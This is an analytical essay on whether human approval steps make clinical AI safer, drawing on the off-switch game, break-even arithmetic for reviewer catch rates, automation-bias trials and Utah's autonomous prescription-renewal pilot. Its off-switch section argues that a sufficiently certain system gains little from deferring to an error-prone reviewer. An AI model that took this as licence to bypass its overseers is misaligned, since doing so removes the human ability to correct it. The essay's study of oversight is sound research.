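Deferring is strictly better if the action has any chance of helping and any chance of harming. Even a system that is 99.9% sure that an action will help gains a little by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. The theorem assumes that there is no penalty for getting the information, and their game likewise has no penalty for waiting.

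The result weakens when the reviewer makes mistakes. If she allows an action of value $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$, deferring to her is worth $E[\pi(U)U]$. For example, if she approves nine proposals in ten at random, deferring is worth $0.9E[U]$, which is worse than acting at once if $E[U]$ is positive and worse than doing nothing if it is negative. Her review helps only to the extent that her decisions correlate with the action's real value.

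For a normally distributed $U$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the reviewer reverses what the system would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of the reviewer's judgement, which grows with the system's uncertainty. The second is the loss the reversals would cause if they were random. As the system becomes more certain that an action is good, a reviewer who makes mistakes becomes less useful and eventually does net harm. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)*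 extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

### Working the numbers

Suppose an action helps by 1 with probability 0.95 and harms by 10 with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented. If the system acts alone, the expected value is

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.45$$

A perfect reviewer who took no time would stop every harmful action and raise this to 0.95, a gain of 0.5. A reviewer with catch rate $q$ gains $0.5q$. If each review also has a delay cost $c$, review adds

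$$0.5q - c$$

At $c = 0.2$, review helps patients only if the catch rate $q$ exceeds 0.4. If $q$ were 0.3, the expected value with review would be 0.40, so patients would do slightly better if the system acted alone.

This assumes the reviewer never refuses a good proposal. If she refuses one in ten of them, she loses another 0.095, and the catch rate she needs rises to 59%.

More generally, if a share $e$ of proposals is wrong and each wrong one does harm $H$, the reviewer must catch more than a fraction $c/(eH)$ of the wrong proposals. This holds as long as acting alone is better than doing nothing, as it is in every row below.

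| Error rate | Harm per error | Delay cost | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.2 | over 40% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.05 | over 10% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.05 | over 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.2 | even 100% is too low |
| 1% | 50 | 0.2 | over 40% |

Cutting a system's error rate from 5% to 1% can make review no longer worthwhile. But if the remaining errors are five times as harmful, the reviewer must still catch the same share of them to justify the review. A system that has become more accurate mainly on easy cases may therefore need as much review as before.

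By the same arithmetic, reviewing selected actions is better than reviewing everything, though it is difficult to know in advance where the errors will be. If the designers can identify a tenth of proposals that contain 80% of the errors, and send only those to the reviewer, the gain is $0.4q - 0.02$ at the original error rate, harm per error and loss from delay. Review is then worthwhile if the catch rate is above 5%.

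The values of $q$, $c$, $e$ and $H$ for a given task have to come from studies of real reviewers, delays and errors.

### What would count against the case

If reviewers of a particular kind of order catch fewer errors than the formula's break-even rate, the approval step does more harm than good and the safety argument for it fails. That result would not weaken the argument for a hard stop on an excessive dose, because a hard stop does not rely on a reviewer. The argument for a hard stop would fail if there were evidence that it harms more patients, by blocking treatment they need, than it protects.

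Liu and Liu make two predictions about their scheme for narrowing an agent's permissions. Its warning indicators should be better than the usual measures of patient severity and task performance at predicting failures, such as an agent carrying on when it should have handed over. The scheme should also result in fewer of these failures than existing safeguards do, without an unacceptable rise in workload or needless handovers. They accept that large enough studies finding no such effects would justify reassessing the framework.

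Brown and Yamoah call their principles hypotheses and ask for research on whether human override is feasible where staff are scarce, but they do not say what finding would make them give up human override. A trial could hardly refute the accountability argument, though a change in who is responsible for harm might weaken it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* cites an American Medical Association proposal to share responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians. If hospitals were legally responsible for their systems' renewals, patients could have recourse without a doctor signing each one.

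The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" independently validated evidence establishes that they are safe, effective, equitable and transparent. It wants peer-reviewed studies in real clinics with representative patients, and continued reporting of harm and near misses. But it also requires "appropriate physician oversight", which could mean either monitoring with regular audits or a doctor's approval of every renewal. Good enough studies could satisfy the College under the first reading but not the second, because a renewal that needs a doctor's approval is not autonomous.

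## The case that human approval protects less than it promises

An approval step is worth the delay only if the reviewer catches enough of the system's errors, and critics of human oversight doubt that she will. They argue that a reviewer makes a doubtful system look safe, and they want its makers and buyers to prove it is safe before anyone relies on it. They do not usually conclude that the system should act alone.

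Critics make three separate claims: that people cannot do the reviewing task, that they could do it but lack the time, information or standing, and that having a reviewer weakens the pressure to test the system first. These problems need different remedies. Longer appointments, for example, would help a hurried doctor but not one who cannot do the reviewing task.

### The ironies of automation

The classic argument that people cannot supervise automation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks the designers could not automate, including noticing when the machine has failed and taking over from it. Operators get less practice at both as the machine improves.

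Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a machine may no longer be an expert. The expert also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would lack that experience. The same could happen with warfarin. A doctor who has only ever approved a program's doses may not recognise an odd one that a doctor with twenty years of setting doses might notice. Saha, McNutt and colleagues (2026) report from a year-long study of cancer specialists using AI that early gains hid "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of expert judgement. This is worrying, but it is not a measured fall in the catch rate.

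Human attention also lapses. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. This finding applies more directly to monitoring than to approval, since an approver has to respond to every case, but people can respond without paying attention. Plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, and Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approver may also see very few errors. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and a doctor reviews 50 a day, she will see a wrong one about once every 20 working days.

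Bainbridge argues that checking a superior decision-maker is "an impossible task". If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot follow its work and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if a plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

This argument is weaker when the reviewer has information that the program lacks. A doctor who knows that her patient has started drinking heavily can reject a dosing program's proposal even if the program is better at calculating doses. Approval is therefore more likely to work when the reviewer has met the patient than when she sees only the data the program has already used.

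### Too little time, information or standing

Some reviewers could do the task if they had fewer cases or more time. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, as saying that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Suppose a doctor receives 120 renewal requests a day and needs two minutes to check each one properly, or four hours in total. If the clinic gives her one hour, she has 30 seconds for each request.

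*Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, a paper on AI-written clinical notes, argues that clinicians have a finite "verification budget" and stop regarding the tool as legitimate once checking and correcting its notes takes more effort than they can spare. It adds that current research probably overestimates how long such tools will remain viable in high-risk settings, because it neglects the fatigue that builds up from constant checking. A hospital that runs only a short pilot could make the same overestimate.

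Human intervention can do harm when the people intervening lack information. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. The automatic safety system had the measurement they lacked and had started pumps, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut the pumps off, which made the accident worse.

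A reviewer also needs the standing to refuse. If a junior doctor must write a justification when she rejects a proposal but not when she accepts one, the procedure pushes her towards accepting.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's main concern is who takes the blame after a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. Early headlines attributed the Three Mile Island accident to human error, but it later emerged that a clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

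In another of Elish's cases, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Even so, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at her phone, but Elish argues that people tend to find it hard to take over suddenly from a machine that usually works, so Uber's reliance on her also deserved scrutiny.

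Certification can build this kind of blame into a system. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though failed handovers have contributed to crashes. A dosing program could likewise meet its specification by displaying a proposed dose and waiting for approval. If a doctor then approved a wrong dose, the program would still count as working correctly, and only she would count as having failed.

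The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to a competent, trained person with the necessary authority. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that this leaves clinicians accountable for overseeing a system they cannot independently verify. The literature has mostly accepted the arrangement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found thirteen papers that keep the clinician responsible and only two that note the growing influence of vendors, developers and workflow designers on the decision. Some participants in the focus groups for *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* feared that confident AI output would sway clinicians who lack the expertise to interpret it, while others doubted that human decisions are any more reliable.

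This weakens the argument that a signed approval provides accountability. If the person who signed could not have detected the error, blaming her gives the developer and the hospital less reason to fix its cause.

Elish does not claim that this always happens. When software faults in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine caused massive overdoses, the blame fell on the manufacturer. Her cases illustrate a pattern in public blame, mostly in the United States, but do not show how common it is or how courts assign liability. They are also weak evidence about the catch rate, since a hospital could unfairly blame reviewers who stopped most errors.

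### A reviewer in place of proof

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the policies legitimize faulty algorithms without fixing them and help vendors and agencies avoid accountability.

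A hospital pharmacist might object that a dosing program makes too many errors. If the manager replies that a doctor approves every dose, the objection loses its force, even though nobody has measured how many errors the doctors catch. Without the approval step, the hospital might have demanded a better program.

Since 2016, American law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition does not require evidence that the professional catches errors.

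Green's argument depends on his claim about reviewers' ability to catch errors. If they did catch most errors, a system with a reviewer would deserve much of the trust it received. A survey of policies also cannot show how much more testing developers would have done if nobody had required oversight. Finally, Green wrote about government decisions, while makers of drug pumps and other medical devices already have to satisfy a safety regulator, so his warning is most relevant to software that such a regulator doesn't cover.

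### What the critics want instead

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved. For the dosing program, the hospital would need to show that its own doctors catch the program's errors while working at their usual pace. A private hospital has no obvious counterpart to the democratic review, but a state-run pilot like Utah's does.

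Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, consider a simple human-in-the-loop rule inadequate because they expect meaningful oversight to become harder as AI outputs become more numerous and time-sensitive. To make institutions responsible too, they propose that before using a system, a hospital document who is responsible for development, integration, local testing, monitoring, training and incident review, and who has the authority to suspend the system. If a doctor approved a wrong dose after others had failed to monitor the system, the record would name those people as well as the doctor.

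Practical guidance has begun to reflect the complaint about blame. *From Algorithm to Bedside* sorts clinical uses of AI into green, yellow and red zones. It puts arrangements that transfer liability to clinicians "without meaningful control" in the red zone, alongside autonomous prescribing.

Requiring proof before use can harm patients by delaying care. In the Tanzanian clinics that Brown and Yamoah describe, waiting for a study of human oversight could leave people with tuberculosis undiagnosed. The critics' position is strongest where patients can get adequate care without the system.

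### Non-delegable junctures

Critics also want people to review fewer things and have more say over them. In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) propose a design based on *non-delegable junctures*. These are stages of a process where people set the standard for doing the work well, and where handing the work to a machine would destroy that standard, however capable the machine is. Consent is a good example from care, although not one of theirs, because even a perfect prediction of what a patient would agree to is not the patient's consent.

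Lehle and Kaesmayr develop the idea for qualitative content analysis, a research method for sorting interviews and other texts into categories. They identify three junctures:

- choosing the concepts and background knowledge that the analysis will use
- accepting, changing or rejecting the categories that an AI agent proposes
- discussing the finished categories with the people studied, or with colleagues, before applying them

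The software enforces these steps. It will not use a version of the background knowledge until a person has approved it, and it will not start sorting texts until someone has documented the discussion. One agent helps develop the categories and another applies them, and neither can change the approved rules while running. The second agent sorts the texts without asking for approval of each one, and a log links each result to the human decisions behind it. The log does not rely on the model's account of its own reasoning, which may misrepresent how it reached an answer.

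Under such a design, doctors and pharmacists might decide which drugs and patients a repeat-prescription program covers and when it should refer a case. They would test and approve these rules first, and the program would then renew prescriptions within them. Reviewers would spend their time on a few decisions that affect every patient, instead of 30 seconds on each of several thousand renewals.

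Lehle and Kaesmayr's concept identifies where human authority belongs, which may not be where errors are most dangerous. Calculating a chemotherapy dose would probably count as delegable, because facts about the patient and the drug determine the right answer, yet a mistake could kill the patient. An approval step also cannot ensure careful review. A tired researcher asked to accept or reject an agent's proposed categories could accept them all unread. Lehle and Kaesmayr offer no empirical validation, and they say that each new field would need its own analysis to find its junctures.

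### Bad design or an impossible task

Defenders of approval can reply that these faults come from badly designed approval steps. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* agrees that having a clinician nominally "in the loop" is not enough. It says she must understand how the system fails, be able to inspect the underlying clinical information, have the time and authority to reject the output, and be able to work safely without the system. Few of the reviewers in the critics' examples met all these conditions.

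Bainbridge offers some support for the reply. She recommends a period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that is impractical, and alarms for rare events that people would miss. A clinic could similarly have doctors decide some renewals before they see the program's answer. However, Bainbridge suspects that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. There is also some evidence that clinicians check AI outputs before accepting them. INSEAD Knowledge describes a study of AI imaging in Danish hospitals where staff paused, double-checked outputs and sometimes withheld acceptance until they could reconcile the AI's recommendation with what they saw. This shows that staff made an effort to check, but not how many errors they caught.

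Lehle and Kaesmayr argue that the decline in people's vigilance when they work with reliable machines is structural, and that neither training nor a better interface can fix it. Green is more cautious, calling the potential of better design an "open empirical question", though he doubts that it will be enough.

A trial could settle much of this dispute by giving reviewers the time, information and authority that defenders of approval steps say they need, then measuring how many errors they catch. Experiments on automation bias already measure how people respond to wrong advice, but the dispute is about experienced staff doing the job for months. Researchers could insert known errors among the AI's proposals and use software to stop any approved errors from reaching a patient. If the catch rate stayed above the break-even level for a year, the failures of existing approval steps would be due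 to poor design. If it fell below that level, the critics would be right about that task, and the hospital should stop counting the approval step as a safeguard.

A trial measuring how often reviewers catch wrong proposals would be hard to run without deliberately inserting errors. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, estimating a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 wrong proposals, and so about 96,000 reviewed cases. But inserting errors changes the task. Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a computer's failure rate makes operators distrust it, and a reviewer who sees an error every day will probably be more alert than one who sees one a month. The trial would therefore need to vary how often errors appear and check whether the catch rate falls as they become rarer.

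Even if a study found that reviewers catch most errors, it would not settle whether approval steps weaken the pressure on developers to test their products. Developers might have even less reason to look for errors first if they knew reviewers would catch most of them. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare how thoroughly developers test similar products with and without mandatory review, ideally before and after a change in the rules.

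## The case for giving tested systems wider authority

Critics of human approval want developers to prove that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. Some companies and state officials go further and argue that a system with good enough evidence behind it should act with few or no approvals. They say waiting for a doctor also harms patients, and the doctor's review is often brief. Much of the recent argument concerns Doctronic's pilot in Utah.

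### Harm that goes uncounted

An audit that counts only wrong renewals will make extra review look better than it is, because it misses the harm caused by delay. If a program wrongly renews a drug, the prescription is on file and an investigator can trace an injury back to it. But if a man runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment and has a stroke four months later, the hospital records a stroke, and probably nobody connects it with the delay.

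The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which oversees the pilot, tried to quantify this harm in a memorandum of 6 May. It links patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. It cites a 2014 review article for both figures and no primary study. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cost estimate of more than $100 billion. In the same article, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of that cost to people who cannot get a prescription renewed. The article gives no source for the 30%, and Pavelle's company stands to gain if regulators believe it.

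Even if the totals are right, they do not show how much harm an AI could prevent. They include people who forget their tablets, cannot afford them or stop because of side effects, and faster renewals would do little for most of them. People who take their medicines reliably also tend to look after their health in other ways, so some of the deaths would probably have happened anyway. On Pavelle's figures, renewal problems would cost about $30 billion a year, and the pilot would have to show how much of that an AI can save.

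### Too few doctors, too many decisions

An approval step needs a doctor, and many patients do not have one. The Utah office cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults had no primary care provider in 2023. National estimates range from 9.7% to 25%, depending on the survey. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive at the health system Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. His forecast does not count new providers, though he adds that training has not kept up. He was speaking at the launch of an agreement under which his organisation will test AI tools.

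A primary care doctor gets 10 to 25 prescription renewal requests a day and spends about 30 minutes on them, according to the American Medical Association's *Are yearly visits needed for renewing non-controlled medication prescriptions?* That is between 1.2 and 3 minutes per request, and about 110 hours over 220 working days. Freeing that time is worthwhile but will not make up for a large shortage of doctors. To do that, AI would have to take over much more than renewals. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, envisages AI ordering tests and analysing results so that doctors can manage thousands more patients.

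The need for speed is a stronger reason to do without approvals, but only for some tasks. A doctor cannot realistically decide each dose for fast devices such as automated insulin pumps, so the alternative to automation is a preset dose. But a patient who needs to renew a prescription before their tablets run out next week can wait for a doctor's decision, provided a doctor is available.

### The Utah memorandum

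The Utah office's memorandum addresses a narrower question, whether Doctronic's AI should need a patient's electronic health record before it renews a drug. Without the record, the program relies on the patient's answers and on Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The office begins by conceding that the full record is better. It may contain a kidney test, a new pregnancy, an allergy, or a hospital letter showing that a doctor stopped a prescription that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

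The office then looks at how people usually make these decisions. Emergency doctors often prescribe without a full record, as do telehealth doctors who have never met the patient. In ordinary clinics, a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little individual review. Most states let pharmacists refill a long-term drug in some circumstances from dispensing history alone. In Utah, a pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. The office concludes that a strict requirement for records would hold the AI to a standard that clinicians and pharmacists do not meet in several of these settings.

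The office then points out the weaknesses of its own comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know the patient's history, but a text conversation with an AI offers neither advantage. Missing history matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's program handles. The office therefore says the comparison is "not a complete defense" of the program.

Against these risks, the office sets four considerations: the limited drug list, state oversight with doctors reviewing every renewal at first, the harm from missed medication, and the benefits that the pilot could demonstrate. It then compares three options:

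- Option A would require either the patient's health record or a free telehealth appointment with a clinician.
- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these, but would let patients decline both and would record their reasons.
- Option C would leave the rules unchanged.

The office recommends Option B. It argues that Option A would add little safety, because the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most, and that Option A could shut out patients who have no regular doctor. It also thinks patients under Option B would be about as safe as those using existing channels, and that the value of the pilot's data would probably outweigh the remaining risk.

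Two parts of this reasoning are weak. First, the list did include drugs for which records matter. The same memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring current laboratory results for two blood thinners and an antiplatelet drug, and a blood test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Second, the office argues that records are less necessary because doctors review every renewal, but they do so only in the pilot's first phase, and the case for Option A becomes stronger once that phase ends.

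The comparison with clinic queues is the most relevant, but there is little evidence for it. The office acknowledges that precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited. A pharmacist's emergency refill usually covers the patient until a doctor can decide, whereas Doctronic's renewal replaces the doctor's decision.

### Does poor practice justify a lower standard?

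Comparing an AI with an ideal doctor is unfair if the patient would never have seen one. But the right comparison depends on what each patient would have done without the AI. Let $h_o$ be the rate of serious harm after an ordinary renewal, $h_a$ the rate after an AI renewal and $h_n$ the rate among patients who go without the drug. If a share $s$ of the AI's users would have gone without, and the rest would have had an ordinary renewal, the AI reduces total harm when

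$$s(h_n - h_a) > (1-s)(h_a - h_o)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that harm follows 2 in 1,000 ordinary renewals and 3 in 1,000 AI renewals, and affects 10 in 1,000 patients who go without treatment. The AI then does more good than harm if over 12.5% of its users would otherwise have gone without treatment. If harm followed 6 in 1,000 AI renewals, the share would have to exceed 50%. An AI at least as safe as ordinary practice would cause no net harm whoever used it, as long as going without treatment was more dangerous than either.

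Poor access can therefore justify accepting a somewhat less safe system, but mainly for people who would otherwise get no care. A convenient app may also attract people who already have a doctor but dislike waiting. The Utah office acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" among the program's users, so the value of $s$ is uncertain. Asking each user what they would have done without the service might help, although their answers would be only a rough guide.

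Average harm also doesn't measure how errors cluster. A careless doctor endangers her own patients, while a flaw in a widely used program can affect everyone with the same condition in the same week. The developer may be able to correct the flaw everywhere at once, but only after somebody notices it. Two ways of delivering care with the same average error rate may therefore need different safeguards.

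Clinics could also improve ordinary practice without AI. The AMA advises doctors to use state laws that allow prescriptions to run longer than a year. It gives the example of a patient in South Carolina who takes a blood-pressure drug and last had a visit and blood tests 14 months ago. The doctor renews the drug for another 24 months, orders new tests and asks the patient to book a visit. This avoids a gap in treatment and reduces the number of renewal requests. Longer prescriptions do not help people who have no doctor, so the argument that AI improves access is strongest for them.

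### Who bears the risk

Allen (2026), a medical student who supports the Utah pilot, argues that it is needed because data on AI's real-world effects are so scarce. Doctors can collect some of that data without giving the program autonomy, by reviewing every renewal and recording the program's mistakes before any reach a patient. But a trial with a doctor at every step cannot fully measure how much time patients save without one, so at some point researchers must let the program act alone to test its main benefit.

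Until the results are in, patients bear much of the risk. The Utah office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals in the pilot. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI.

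If developers had to pay for the harm their systems cause, they would have a financial reason to limit what those systems do alone, but compensation would not undo a fatal bleed. The patients with most to gain from the pilot may also be the least able to refuse it, since many have no doctor. N. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, told Managed Healthcare Executive that AI renewal is not necessarily risky. But he worries that it could become the default for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, while wealthier patients keep seeing a doctor in person.

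### Wider authority within limits

Few supporters of wider authority want AI to prescribe without limits. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and injections. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a newer Utah pilot run by August AI may refill existing prescriptions but not start drugs or change doses. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that another pilot, which prescribes for acne, covers only eight topical medicines. Supporters and opponents therefore mostly agree that there should be limits, but disagree about whether a doctor must approve each action within them and how soon that approval can end.

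The companies also hope to give their systems wider authority. Pavelle expects AI to prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections soon. These infections are common and their treatment follows standard protocols, but prescribing for them requires a diagnosis, which renewing a prescription usually does not. A system's record on renewals would be weak evidence of how well it diagnoses infections.

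The evidence behind Doctronic's launch comes from the company's own 2025 study of urgent-care telehealth cases. Its AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five cases, and its treatment plan agreed with theirs in 99%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so these results provide little evidence of whether the AI can tell that a drug a patient has taken for years is no longer suitable.

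### The American Medical Association's objection

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) in January that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as finding an answer. The AMA has also warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, points out that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed.

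Supporters can reply that in the AMA's South Carolina example, a doctor renewed a drug 14 months after the last tests. If that is acceptable, it is hard to insist that every renewal needs fresh results. But the doctor also ordered tests, asked for a visit and remained responsible for the patient, whereas Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber when its AI renews a drug and leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, says Doctronic's program has so far been too cautious, often referring uncontroversial decisions to doctors. That may reassure people worried about reckless renewals, but it does not show that the program refers the dangerous cases.

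The AMA's position could support either a permanent ban on autonomous prescribing or a temporary one. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that AMA delegates voted in June 2026 to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous AI tools to have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective, and to work at the direction of the treating physician. A tool that renewed a prescription without that physician's knowledge would fail the second condition, however good its data.

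The association's October framework for AI agents is more open. Kallur writes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence" under the framework, and that oversight can change as the evidence does. That is close to what supporters of wider authority want. But Whyte doubts that an AI practising alone could meet the high standards he thinks it should face, HealthDay reports. In November, the AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* drew "a clear line" between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine. If renewing a prescription counts as practising medicine, better test results could earn an AI the authority to do it under the October framework, but not under the line drawn in November.

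## Do people at the approval step catch errors?

Researchers have mostly studied this by showing clinicians wrong advice and recording how often they followed it. The results seldom give a catch rate directly, because many experiments measure whether the clinician's final answer was right, and a clinician can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong answer. Still, the results give a fair idea of how strongly wrong advice sways clinicians who could have got the case right.

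### Wrong suggestions on scans

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category next to each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product and made the first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

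| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Readers may have caught slightly more errors than this, because some may have rejected the suggestion but chosen a different wrong category. A hospital would also be unlikely to buy a product that was wrong on 30% of images, so the figures do not apply directly to practice.

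In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, one expert who was unusually unwilling to accept the AI's marks could account for much of the difference between the groups.

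### Trials with language models

Language models give fluent reasons for their answers, which might make wrong answers harder to reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

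Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Physicians also ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice, compared with 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If those physicians matched the first group on the three sound cases, they must have chosen the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones. That figure includes physicians who never looked at the flawed advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who read a wrong recommendation therefore probably got the diagnosis right less than 62% of the time.

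A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues meant to help reviewers catch errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Other models may also be better at spotting errors that a researcher has inserted than errors they would have made themselves.

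*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians on a system's own errors instead of planted ones. The system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

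When a physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Physicians who saw no support for CORA's wrong answer in its cited sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought a source supported it.

The 65% catch rate covers only physicians who already had the right answer. The study's counts imply another 44 cases in which both the physician and CORA were wrong, and none of these ended with a right answer. Physicians therefore finished with the right answer in about a third of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong.

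CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians were less accurate with its help than CORA was alone. They rejected its right answers more often than they caught its wrong ones. If they had been approving CORA's answers for patients, their review would have increased the number of errors from 92 to 128.

That result may not hold outside the test. The questions came from public benchmarks that may have been in the training data of the underlying model, Llama 4. CORA with the same model scored only 62.2% on open-ended questions about cases published after the model was trained. The formats differ too much for a direct comparison, but a doctor's review would probably help more on unfamiliar cases.

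### What raises or lowers the catch rate

Experience helps in most of these studies. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which 20 radiology residents received wrong risk estimates with written breast-imaging cases. Senior training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), although the paper calls for larger studies to confirm this. This is probably because senior doctors more often have a firm view of their own to compare with the AI's estimate. A clinic that assigns approvals to its most junior staff because the work looks routine would lose this protection.

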